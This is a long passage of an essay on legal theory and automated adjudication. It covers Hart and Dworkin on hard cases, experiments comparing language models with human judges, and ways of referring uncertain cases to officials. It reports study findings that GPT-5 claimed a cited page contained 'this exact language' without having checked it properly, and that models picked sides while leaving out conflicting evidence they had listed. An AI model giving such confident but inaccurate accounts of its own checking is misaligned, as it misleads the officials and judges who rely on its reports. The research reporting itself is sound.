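Dworkin's best-known example was *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. As Schauer points out, the judges on both sides accepted that the wording of the statute on wills gave Palmer the property. The majority nevertheless refused to let him have it, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the majority was applying law that already existed.

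Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, returned to his claim that hard cases have right answers. In his account, the judge looks for the principles that best fit and justify the constitution, the statutes and the earlier decisions, then works out what they imply for the case. One set of principles fits better than another if a person who held it would have enacted more of the existing law. If two sets fit about equally well, the judge has to ask which is the better justification morally. Dworkin imagined a superhuman judge, Hercules, doing this for an entire legal system. Ordinary judges manage a small part of the work and can get it wrong.

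Judge Jacobs thought that the couple test often has no right answer. A follower of Dworkin would reply that it always has one, even if two careful tribunals cannot agree on it. Disagreement alone does not refute this, since people also disagree about historical events that happened in only one way. But a historian might find a letter that settles what happened, whereas it is hard to say what evidence would settle whether Mr P was married in all but name.

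### Easy cases and bad results

Schauer reminds his readers of the driver of a pickup truck, with a family and a picnic on board, who sees the sign at the park gate and turns round. No court will ever hear about this family. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn said that litigated cases bear about the same relation to ordinary disputes as homicidal mania does to normal life. Anyone who studies law mainly through appeals will therefore think it far less certain than it is.

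Schauer also defends following a rule even when the result is poor. Hart had compared legal rules with promises. A person may break a promise to visit a friend if someone dangerously ill needs her care, but she was still under a rule to keep promises, even though nobody could list all the exceptions in advance. Hart came close to saying that every legal rule has an open-ended "unless" of this kind. Schauer thinks this describes the habits of common-law judges, who often change a rule as they apply it, rather than a necessary feature of law. A legal system can refuse to let judges, officials and police officers add exceptions, because they may be wrong about what is best, and accept that some results will be bad.

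In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted a harsh result in order to enforce a federal statute as written. The statute required certain papers to be filed "prior to December 31". The Lockes filed theirs on 31 December and lost their mining claims, despite arguing that Congress had obviously meant to include the last day of the year. Schauer also notes that courts have often let people inherit from someone whose death they had some part in. So *Riggs*, though famous, does not represent American law as a whole.

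### Six sources of difficulty

Hard cases differ in what makes them hard, and so in what would help.

A case can be hard because a word in the rule is vague. If drivers must switch on their lights "after dark", lawyers will disagree about whether dusk counts. The drafters could have foreseen this disagreement and prevented most of it by writing "from thirty minutes after sunset".

An evaluative standard, such as the "best interests" of a child, causes a different kind of disagreement. Suppose one parent offers a settled home and the other offers more time and a school where the child is happy. Two judges could know every detail of both households and still disagree, because they give different weight to stability and happiness. Measuring either more accurately would not help them, though a light meter might help people who disagree about whether it is dusk.

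The standard example of an unforeseen exception is an ambulance. In *Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning*, an engineer encodes the rule against vehicles in the park with two inputs, whether something is a vehicle and whether it is in the park. Both are true of an ambulance in the park, so the program forbids it. A human expert might realise that emergency vehicles need separate treatment. The program cannot flag its answer as strange, and its input form has no field for the type of vehicle.

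A case can be hard because two rules conflict. In the 1860s a federal statute made it a crime to wilfully obstruct a mail carrier, and a Kentucky sheriff named Kirby had a warrant to arrest a carrier for murder. He could not carry out the warrant without holding up the mail. The Supreme Court held in 1868 that the statute did not cover the arrest. Lawyers have general maxims for such conflicts, for example that a later law prevails over an earlier one and a specific law over a general one. These two maxims conflict with each other when the earlier law is the more specific one.

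A case can also be hard because no earlier decision settles it. For example, a careless driver injures a child, and the mother, who was at home, suffers shock at the hospital two hours later. Earlier decisions have compensated parents who suffered shock from seeing such an accident, but none grants or rules out a claim like hers. The court has to work out why those parents won and whether the reason depended on their being at the roadside. *Fundamental Limits* recommends not automating an area of law if its rules are too uncertain to state, unless someone with authority settles them first.

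Finally, a case can be hard because a clear rule has a harsh result, as it did for the Lockes. The saying that hard cases make bad law uses "hard" in this sense. *Locke* was also hard in the sense that reasonable people could disagree about it, and three of the nine justices dissented. A program could easily have compared the filing date with the deadline, but the justices disagreed about whether a court may correct a deadline that Congress had probably got wrong.

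Disputed facts create a different difficulty from unclear law. Suppose the passenger in the station says he had only closed his eyes, while the officer says he was snoring. The law is clear on either version, and camera footage might settle which is true, but it could not show what is in a child's best interests. Missing facts can also prevent an automated service from giving an answer. *Fundamental Limits* gives the example of a tool that tells people whether they receive enough support from a former spouse. The answer usually depends on the former spouse's income, which the user often does not know.

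The cases that lawyers find hard differ somewhat from the cases that a program gets wrong. Almost any lawyer would easily decide to let in an ambulance on its way to a heart attack, but the two-question program gets this case wrong. Good judges disagree about the custody dispute, but a program can handle it tolerably by asking a judge for her finding, as the bankruptcy program did. Any method for detecting cases that a program should not settle has to cover both those that lawyers find hard and those that the program gets wrong.

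### The argument against complete procedures

These difficulties suggest a general argument against trying to write the whole of a law as a rule-based procedure:

1. A rule-based procedure decides only by tests that its author fixed beforehand.
2. Some cases turn on considerations that none of the tests name.
3. However many exceptions the author adds, some such considerations will remain.
4. So the procedure will decide some cases wrongly or not at all.

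The argument depends on how legal systems work and on what makes a decision wrong, so it is not a proof. Each of its steps faces a serious objection.

### Defaults

An author can make a procedure decide every case by adding a last line, such as "if no other line applies, refuse the claim". The procedure then has an answer for the mother at the hospital, for roller skates and for anything else that turns up. But a program that refused every claim would also decide every case, so producing an answer is worth little without some reason to think the answer correct.

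Sometimes a program's default is justified because the law has the same default. Criminal law generally permits whatever it does not forbid, so a program that acquits when no offence fits is applying the law. The burden of proof similarly provides a default when facts are missing. But a common-law court does not dismiss the mother's claim just because no earlier parent was in her position. A program that treated every gap as a refusal would prevent the law from developing after the program was written.

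A procedure can also have a person answer a question as open as "Is there any other reason to allow this vehicle?" The test is fixed beforehand, as the argument requires, but the considerations behind the answer are not. Such a procedure can be complete and always right, provided the person always answers correctly. The argument therefore applies only to procedures that don't use human judgement.

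### Adding exceptions

A park keeper who learns about the ambulance can add a line for emergency vehicles, and later lines for wheelchairs, mowers and memorials. She does not need a separate line for every possible combination of facts. If twenty yes-or-no facts could matter, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, but if one of those facts is whether the vehicle is on an emergency call, a single line that admits such vehicles settles half of them. Hart conceded that in a world with a finite number of known features, lawmakers could provide for everything in advance. The keeper's real problem is that a fact missing from her list may matter.

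She will therefore never finish, but this may not matter much. After a few years, surprises might make up one arrival in a hundred or one in a million. The argument holds at either rate, but anyone deciding whether to automate a particular law would want to know which is closer.

Someone also has to notice an error before a programmer can correct it. The two-question program records only that a vehicle tried to enter and was refused, so nobody can tell from its records that the vehicle was an ambulance. Someone has to complain, appeal or look at the gate. Even then, the correction usually comes too late for the person whose case exposed the error, because a line added to the program next month helps only later patients. A common-law court that makes an exception applies it to the person in front of it, so the mother at the hospital can win the case that changes the rule.

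### Turning standards into precise rules

Officials can also convert a standard into many rules before any machine has to apply it. Hart describes legislatures that require industries to charge a "fair rate" or keep a "safe system" of work, then leave a specialist agency to hold inquiries and specify what those terms mean for each industry. Courts do something similar, more slowly, when their decisions on reasonable care become precedents. For some years Montana told drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". The state's supreme court struck down this standard in 1998, and Montana went back to numerical speed limits.

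Hart also explains when a precise rule is likely to work. Some facts, such as the killing of a person, nearly always outweigh whatever accompanies them, so the law can forbid killing and list a few exceptions, such as self-defence. In other areas, such as which side of the road people drive on, almost any uniform rule will do. Precise rules are less suited to reasonable care, because the burden of a precaution varies with the circumstances. Stopping to look and listen is usually almost no burden to a driver, but the delay may do great harm if he has a man bleeding to death in the car.

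Precise rules can therefore handle many more cases than the vague original wording suggests, but they change the law a little. Under a fixed speed limit, a driver can legally go too fast in freezing fog and be fined for a harmless speed on an empty road. The law students who replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the poverty line made this kind of change without authority. The change would be much larger for a child's best interests, because no fact regularly outweighs the others.

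### Accepting bad results

Schauer's defence of rules casts doubt on the claim that some cases depend on considerations that no test includes. Whether they do varies between legal systems. In *Locke*, the court refused to let Congress's probable intention affect the outcome. If a whole legal system worked this way, a program that compared the dates would always be legally right, however much people disliked the results. The argument against procedures therefore depends on the assumption that officials may sometimes depart from the wording of the law to avoid a bad result. American courts do so in some cases but not others. Hart thought that every legal system compromises between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and questions left open for an informed official to settle later.

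This is a good reply for harsh results and for some unforeseen exceptions. It doesn't help with the other sources of difficulty, because a judge can't decide a case by following the wording unless the wording gives an answer. The phrase "best interests" doesn't give one, and nor does a statute that doesn't address the question.

The case for applying a rule literally, even when the result is bad, also depends on someone being able to change the rule. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court enforced the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, and accepted that this would cost the public millions of dollars. Congress amended the Act later that year. The court could leave the bad result to Congress because the judgment was public and everybody could see the statute's effect. In an automated system, a tenant who loses a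 month's benefit because of a badly chosen line of code may never find out that the line exists.

The argument for restraint rests on distrust of officials who make exceptions as they see fit. When a program decides, the official at the counter loses that power, but whoever chose the program's tests gains some of it. If a contractor chose them instead of the legislature, the distrust should extend to the contractor.

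### Right answers without a method

Even if Dworkin is right that the hardest cases have right answers, there may be no procedure for finding them. Mathematics offers a parallel. There is always a right answer to whether a computer program will eventually stop on a given input, but Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no general procedure can find that answer for every program. Nobody has proved anything comparable about law. But Hercules is a standard for judging an answer, and Dworkin never offered him as a method that a clerk or a computer could carry out.

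Dworkin and Hart would object to a program's decision on different grounds. Dworkin would say that a program that lets Elmer Palmer inherit gets the law wrong. Hart would not say this of a program that keeps out the child's electric car, because the law had not yet settled the matter. He would object that a programmer who had never heard of electric toy cars made the choice, by picking three features of an ordinary car. Hart described this as settling questions "in advance, but also in the dark", and his objection holds even if people like the result.

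One response to both objections is to make the program's output final. *Fundamental Limits* points out that the parties to a smart contract, an agreement that a computer carries out automatically, can consent to be bound by whatever the code produces. Hart's comparison with a game shows that they then give up any standard by which the output could be wrong. A scorer's ruling may be final, but he still has a duty to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever he announces, he could never be wrong, and the players would be playing a different game. Two companies can agree to such an arrangement, but a benefit claimant has not, and the council owes her what the statute provides.

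### Explicit rules and other machines

A narrower version of the argument survives these replies. If the law lets officials act on considerations that nobody has listed, no list of explicit tests will give the right result in every case without a person's judgement somewhere in the procedure. Some of the wrong results will also look routine. The argument still allows a great deal of automation, since a list of tests may be right about nearly every vehicle that reaches the park gate. It is no reason to prefer an official who is right less often.

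The argument is much weaker for a machine that learns from examples. Once trained, such a model also decides by a fixed calculation, so in a sense its tests are fixed beforehand too, but nobody had to name each consideration in advance. If the model takes in a full description of the scene at the gate, the siren and the patient can affect its output even though no programmer thought of ambulances. Hart's complaint about ignorance of fact was that lawmakers have to decide before they know what the case will be. That complaint applies much less to a machine that receives the details once the case has arisen. *Fundamental Limits* is suitably cautious, and says only that the limits on rule-based systems may not apply to machine learning.

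Indeterminacy of aim is harder to avoid. If the council has never chosen between keeping the park quiet and allowing electric toy cars, a model trained on its past decisions cannot learn that choice from them. The model will still produce an output, and if the gatekeeper acts on it, that output becomes the park's policy on toy cars even though the council never decided the question.

The choice of training examples also matters. A model trained on appeal judgments would learn only from disputes that reached a court, and not from the many occasions when people followed the rule without dispute. A council's complete files would be more representative, but most of the cases in them would be easy, so the model would learn little from them about hard ones.

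Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, objects to learned systems as well as explicit rules. He describes a study that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from groups of words in its judgments, with an average accuracy of 79 per cent. Predicting a decision is a different task from making one. A judge in a hard case has to give reasons that other lawyers can examine, and her ruling may set the rule for later cases, so she sometimes has good reason to depart from the pattern of earlier decisions. Lucy argues that enthusiasts for algorithmic judges promise a certainty that is incompatible with how appeal courts decide hard cases, and that they would be replacing adjudication instead of improving it. His argument concerns hard cases in the higher courts and is mainly about what judging is. It does not show that a machine would reach worse results, least of all on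 routine claims.

Only trials on actual cases can show how well a learned system handles considerations that the rules don't list. A fair trial would have to check both for reading a rule too literally and for departing too freely from its wording. A model trained on many accounts of emergencies may well let the ambulance through without an explicit exception. But the same tendency to look past the wording could lead it to accept the Lockes' papers a day late, which the Supreme Court held the law did not allow.

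## How language models decide under rules and standards

A language model doesn't need a list of tests to answer whether Ms Hale and Mr Dunn live together as a married couple. An official could give it the guidance and the file on her claim, and get back a yes or no with a page of reasons. The model applies a word such as "couple" or "reasonable" based on how people have used it in the judgments, statutes and ordinary talk the model learned from, and on everything else in the file. Researchers have begun to test how well such models decide.

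Some judges have already consulted language models. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He called the answer helpful, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, although the issue did not decide the case. Kieffaber (2025) compares Newsom's opinion to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess. The comparison is limited because the rules of chess determine who won, while assessing a machine's judgment requires first deciding what a good judgment would have been.

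### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. For that experiment, reported in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) adapted the appeal from a real case at an international tribunal. The judges had 55 minutes, and the briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue.

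The case came in four versions. The lower court's decision either followed a precedent or did not, and the briefs portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically. Each judge saw only one version. If judges decide by the law, they should uphold the lower court more often when it followed the precedent, and the portrayal of the defendant should make no difference.

By contrast, the judges' decisions were strongly linked to sympathy but not to the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, and the students followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy. GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran tried different prompts but could not make it decide more like the judges. They called it a "formalist", meaning a judge who sticks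 to legal rules and sets aside considerations such as fairness or sympathy.

Posner and Saran also write that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges did. Whether it did depends on how much weight the precedent deserved, and Spamann and Kloehn describe it as weak. A judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily ignoring the law, and GPT-4o may have given it too much. The sympathy effect is harder to justify, but the evidence for it comes from only 31 judges. Each of the four versions had about eight judges, so a single vote could change a result by 12 or 13 percentage points.

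### A car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a problem in choice of law, the body of law that determines which state's law governs a dispute. For example, two Nebraska residents might crash into each other in Kansas, and one might sue the other in a third state. Under an older rule, the court applies Kansas law because the accident happened there. Under a modern standard, it applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, so the judge has to weigh the place of the crash against the parties' shared home and other connections. Some American states use the rule and others the standard, so researchers can test both on the same accident.

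In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) had run this experiment with 61 federal judges, giving each 50 minutes. They varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska or the reverse, and whether the sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a blog, they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as the old rule required.

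Posner described the comparison with AI in an April 2026 lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI applied the governing law with complete consistency and no mistakes.

| Who decided | Case | Did the law affect the decision? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 judges | War crimes | No clear effect | Strongly |
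| 91 law students | War crimes | Strongly | No clear effect |
| GPT-4o | War crimes | Strongly | No |
| 61 judges | Car accident | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| GPT-5 | Car accident | Yes, in every answer | No |

The two models behaved alike, whereas sympathy seemed to drive the group of judges in the war-crimes case and had no detectable effect on the group in the car-accident case. The finding that human judges are realists is therefore less certain than the finding that these models are formalists.

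### The scoring key

GPT-5's perfect record depends on how errors are defined. Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's definition, which counts a departure from the law as an error. This works well for the rule, under which a judge who applied Nebraska law to a crash in Kansas made an error.

The answer key names one state as correct even under the standard, though Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge who chose the other state may have been using the discretion that the standard gives her. Judges who favoured the place of the accident may have been following the old rule out of habit, but the place of the accident is also a factor they must weigh under the standard. GPT-5's score is therefore good evidence that it can apply a rule of this kind, but under the standard it shows only that GPT-5 always chose the answer the researchers considered better.

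A hundred answers from GPT-5 are closer to one judge's answer repeated than to the answers of a hundred judges. If GPT-5 had misread the standard, it would probably have done so in nearly every run, and its score might have been close to zero instead of perfect. A different accident could have produced that result, and the experiment used only one basic story. GPT-5's training text may also have included a discussion of the original study, which was in print before OpenAI released the model.

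The conditions also favoured the machine because the judges had less than an hour for an unfamiliar problem, without the clerks and weeks of reflection that a federal judge normally has. This makes the comparison unfair to judges in appeal courts, but fairer for a benefit office, where an official may have less than an hour for the whole file.

The participants in both experiments read finished papers and did not have to find facts. The first judge in Mr P's case, by contrast, had to decide whether to believe a story about an aunt who handed over large sums in cash. The results therefore concern only classifying facts and applying law, two of the four kinds of work in a benefit decision.

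### Is formalism a virtue?

Posner doubts that the models' formalism makes them good judges. Law students also apply the law rigidly, he said in the lecture, and he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students' lack of experience does not make them wrong to disregard whether a defendant is likeable. Spamann and Klöhn themselves call the sympathy effect "bias". Ms Hale's payments should not depend on whether the official likes her.

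A stronger reason for doubt is that the two experiments provide little evidence about cases where applying a rule literally would defeat its purpose. Judges sometimes depart from the rule in such cases, as with Fuller's passenger who dozed off in the station. The experiments varied a party's appeal, which the law treats as irrelevant. A judge could ignore a defendant's charm and still refuse to fine the passenger.

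Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to testing this. They studied the tension between following a rule and doing justice in the circumstances, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the same short written cases as laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models were more rigid than the people, and their answers varied less. With these three models, all from 2024 and 2025, reading a rule too literally therefore looks like a greater danger than reading it too loosely. They would be more likely to reject the Lockes' late papers than to excuse them, and they might also fine the passenger.

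Posner's explanation is that developers train the models on the "official story" of law. Judicial opinions present each result as the consequence of rules and precedents, whatever the judge's actual motives, so a model trained on them learns the stated reasoning but not the motives. The explanation also fits the students, who learn law largely from the same opinions. It is still a conjecture, and it leaves open whether the unofficial part of judging is wisdom, prejudice or, as seems likely, some of each.

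### Questions without an agreed answer

Nobody knows the correct sentence for a case, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than people.

When a model's sentences are closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences are, that is evidence of consistency, but only weak evidence of accuracy unless the judges are right on average. Suppose three judges would give the same burglar 2, 4 and 9 years. Their average is 5 years, and they miss it by about 2.7 years on average, while a model that gives 6 years misses it by only 1. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges by an average of 3. Staying near the average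 does make the sentence depend less on whether the burglar gets a lenient or a harsh judge, which matters a great deal to the burglar.

Examiners can disagree about exam answers even when they mark them against a model solution. *BenGER* (2026), a set of tests in which AI systems apply German law to written facts, had several people mark the same answers without knowing who or what had written them. Their highest and lowest marks for the same answer were about 24 points apart. Some of the AI markers were 6 to 18 points more generous to machine-written answers than the rest of the panel. A small improvement on a legal benchmark may therefore reflect who marked the answers.

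Models also tend to pick a side when they can decline to. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave several models claims on which the evidence conflicted, and allowed them to report the conflict. In one version, each model first listed the evidence for and against. GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of the 33 cases where it chose a side. These were general factual claims, and a court usually does have to choose a side despite opposing evidence. But an official who received only the model's verdict would not learn that the evidence conflicted.

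### Consistency

If a model gives the same answer whenever it sees the same file, claimants in the same position get the same result. That is a large change for a standard. Suppose that 60 out of 100 careful tribunals would treat a pair like Mr P and Ms P as a couple and 40 would not. A single model used by every council might treat all such pairs as couples. The result would no longer depend on who decides the case, but an open question would become a uniform policy that Parliament never adopted. If the policy were a bad one, there would no longer be contrary decisions from 40 tribunals to suggest a problem.

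The policy would also depend on which model the councils bought. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that choosing a language model now requires a legal judgment about that debate. He works for a company that sells legal AI, though his argument does not make the industry look good.

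Models can also decide identical files consistently more easily than files that differ only in wording. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, asked ChatGPT five legal questions, rephrasing each 2,000 times, and the answers changed with the phrasing. His test predates the models of 2026, and GPT-5's steady answers on the car accident may mean that the problem has shrunk. But that experiment varied the facts and the forum rather than the wording, so it does not settle the matter. A benefit office receives the same story in thousands of wordings, and a claimant whose niece writes a fluent letter should not do better than one who fills in the form alone.

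### Convincing reasons

An official or an appeal judge can check a model's written reasons for mistakes, but those reasons are less useful for this than a human judge's because they may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Posner also raised this problem in his lecture.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 by changing page numbers in legal citations and asking whether the cited page supported the point. In one example, a citation to a Supreme Court decision gave page 457, but the passage was on page 462. GPT-5 accepted the citation, quoted the passage, and stated that the cited page contained "this exact language". The paper chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such errors occur. They do show that a model can give a specific, confident account of checking a source without having checked it properly.

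The problem also affects whole decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. The examiners thought the best drafts, notably those from GPT-4.1, resembled real judicial documents in format and tone. But one remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and the examiners concluded that the work would fail outright in a real exam. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners' marks.

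GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and later models are stronger in many fields, but it is less clear whether they are much stronger in law. The ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports on a University of Maryland study in which OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+ on law exams in 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 did not do noticeably better and may have done worse. The researchers see signs of a plateau, but a model that already gets an A+ in some subjects has little room to improve there, and exam grades are a coarse measure.

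### Simple disputes and difficult ones

AI may decide disputes in private arbitration before it does in court. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* recounts that Bridget McCormack, as chief justice of Michigan, reviewed complaints that lower judges had overlooked key evidence or failed to rule on part of a case. She now leads the American Arbitration Association, which provides private alternatives to court. Its AI Arbitrator runs on OpenAI's models and offers a low-cost way to settle disputes that depend on documents, according to Briefly's summary of Feiner's article. It takes the parties through their dispute and drafts a decision with reasons. McCormack acknowledges that it will make mistakes but argues that it can confirm with each side that it has understood the facts and can make sure to rule on every issue.

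Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, say that their product, Arbitrus, already performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. Because they are selling it, their claims need an independent test. A lower price would still matter, because a person with a legal claim worth $20,000 cannot sensibly spend $100,000 on resolving it and may otherwise get no decision at all.

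Models can suit difficult cases as well as simple ones. GPT-5 handled a choice-of-law problem perfectly, although the subject is difficult and federal judges made errors in it. Kaplow distinguishes complicated laws from open-ended ones, and the evidence supports using models on some complicated questions, provided that the law gives an answer and the file contains the facts. The evidence is much weaker for questions that stay open after a competent lawyer has read everything. Models may handle those well too, but perfect agreement with a scoring key cannot show this when the lawyers who wrote the key could reasonably have written a different one.

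In Ms Hale's claim, a language model would be a poor choice for applying the backdating formula, because a few lines of ordinary code give the right date every time and anyone can check them. A model could help with "good cause" once somebody has established that the doctor's letter is genuine, since the guidance and past decisions settle many such claims and a model can read a rambling explanation that doesn't fit any form. It would answer the question about Mr Dunn just as readily. That answer may well be right if her file resembles Louise's and Andy's in the official guide, but if it resembles Mr P's, no experiment so far shows that the model's answer is better than the opposite one.

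## Sorting easy cases from hard ones

A council could let a program settle most housing benefit claims and keep its officials for the hard ones. This arrangement depends on routing, which means deciding which cases the program settles and which go to a person, before anyone knows the right answers. If the program settles the question about Mr Dunn, the official never sees it, so her ability to answer it well doesn't help.

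### Gardner's program

Anne Gardner wrote one of the first programs for sorting easy legal cases from hard ones at Stanford and published a book about it in 1987. According to her dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, a program that reasons about law must distinguish questions it is competent to answer from those that lawyers could seriously argue either way. Her program worked on exam problems about offer and acceptance, the part of contract law used to decide whether an exchange of messages has created a contract. The rules in this area are fairly well defined, and the problems require little everyday knowledge.

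The program processed the events in order and tracked the legal position, such as whether an offer was waiting for a reply. Suppose a baker writes to a mill, "Can you send fifty sacks of flour by Friday at £20 a sack?" The mill answers, "We accept your offer, cash on delivery." Whether they have a contract depends first on whether the baker made an offer or only asked a question.

A program of this kind looks for an answer in its rules, then compares that answer with stored examples. In Gardner's program, these were typical situations rather than real precedents. A question is easy if the rules give an answer that no example contradicts, and hard if the rules give no answer or the examples conflict. One stored example might be a shopper who asks a price without promising to buy, and another might be a regular customer who phrases an order as a polite question. The baker resembles both, so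 the program should treat the baker's case as hard.

At this point, Gardner's program set out the possible arguments as branches of a tree instead of guessing. On one branch, the baker has made an offer, and the next question is whether the mill can accept it while adding "cash on delivery". On the other, the mill's reply is the first offer, and nobody has accepted it yet.

A tree like this also shows when a hard question doesn't matter. If Ms Hale had savings far above the limit for housing benefit, she would get nothing whether or not Mr Dunn was her partner, so the official could skip that question. It therefore makes sense to route individual decision points instead of whole files.

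Checking against examples can catch some cases that rules alone would get wrong. If the program for the park had a stored example of an ambulance on a call, the example would conflict with the rule and the program would flag the question. But this works only if somebody thought to include an example of an ambulance or something similar enough.

Gardner later worked for the special master, a kind of judge's deputy, in a Supreme Court case about who owned the seabed off northern Alaska. In *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, Gardner reported that existing programs could account for a "disappointingly small" share of the reasoning in the case. A state owns the seabed within three miles of its coastline, and a line across the mouth of a bay counts as coastline. A treaty defines a bay in two sentences. The first requires "a well-marked indentation" with "landlocked waters". The second requires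 the indentation to be at least as large as a semicircle drawn on the line across its mouth.

The mouth of southern Harrison Bay is about 12 nautical miles wide, so the semicircle covers ½ × π × 6² ≈ 57 square nautical miles. Both sides agreed that the bay was large enough. Alaska argued that this settled the matter, because any indentation that passes the second test also passes the first. The master disagreed after studying the treaty's drafting history. A program might well have flagged "landlocked" as a hard word, but this dispute was about how the two sentences fit together. A programmer would have had to decide that while encoding the treaty, before the program could look for anything hard.

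Another dispute concerned a mile-long pier. Under the treaty, the three miles ran from the end of the pier. The federal government argued for an exception based on laws about an oil pipeline and building in navigable waters. The master's report cited more than forty statutes, and Gardner points out that nobody could have known beforehand which ones would matter. A program that contained only the treaty and the main statute would have classified the pier as easy.

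### Programs that return "undecided"

A rule-based program can also stop when its rules fail to produce a single answer. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes one for police forces that need to know whether European law lets them share or process personal data. The user describes the situation on a form, and the program returns one of six results. Four are decisions: the law requires the action, forbids it, permits it or leaves it optional. The other two leave the question undecided, either because no rule applies ("indecisive") or because the rules that apply conflict ("contradictory").

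After an indecisive result, the program prompts the user for more information and suggests which missing fact is most likely to lead to a decision. For example, an officer who wants to send a suspect's file abroad may have forgotten to enter whether there is an emergency. After a contradictory result, the program records the conflict for an expert, who resolves it and updates the rules. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most conflicts to come from a badly encoded rule or a missing exception, so the expert will mainly be correcting errors in the program.

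Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, use the term "division by competence" for a similar design, in which rules decide what they can and the unknowns and conflicts go to a language model or a person. Their rule language can treat a missing fact as unknown instead of false. The bankruptcy program treated a missing finding of hardship as false, so if nobody had entered anything about hardship, the result was that Mr Lind still owed his student loan. If the program had treated the finding as unknown, the result would have been that the question couldn't be decided yet.

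Handschuh and colleagues also want programs to distinguish between an unknown answer, an unclear judgement, a reply in the wrong format and a failed request to the language model. This matters for routing because the last two are technical faults. A lawyer can help with an unclear judgement but would waste her time on a file sent to her because a server was down. Some self-driving cars similarly ask a remote person for advice.

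These designs work well for missing facts, gaps in the rules and conflicts between them. They don't help with the ambulance or the passenger asleep in the station, because exactly one rule applies to each and gives a clear answer. An "undecided" result shows that the rules have not given one answer, which is only one of the things that can make a case hard.

### When to refer a case

Learned systems usually attach a probability to each answer, so engineers can refer the least certain cases to a human. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in papers of 1957 and 1970. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a penalty of *c*, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with *c* = 0.2. The system answers yes if the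 probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, so the system doesn't need to distinguish between them.

Chow's rule assumes that whoever receives the case will decide it perfectly, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. Officials also make mistakes. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give a version that allows for this. A case should go to the expert if the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking. In a benefit office, this means referring a claim when

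*m* × *L* > *r* + *h* × *L*,

where *m* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *h* the chance that the official is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *r* the cost of a review. In other words, the machine's expected error cost has to exceed the cost of review plus the official's expected error cost. Suppose a wrong decision costs £1,000 and a review costs £40.

| Chance of error | Machine's expected cost | Review plus official's expected cost | Refer? |
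|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1%, official 3% | £10 | £40 + £30 = £70 | No |
| Machine 10%, official 8% | £100 | £40 + £80 = £120 | No |
| Machine 30%, official 15% | £300 | £40 + £150 = £190 | Yes |

Chow's original rule would refer the claim with a 10 per cent chance of machine error, because the expected cost of an error (£100) is more than the cost of a review (£40). But the official is hardly better than the machine at such claims, so the review costs more than it saves. Even an extremely hard claim may not be worth referring. If the machine and the official would each be wrong 40 per cent of the time, the council would spend £40 on a review without improving accuracy. There may be other reasons to want a person to decide that claim.

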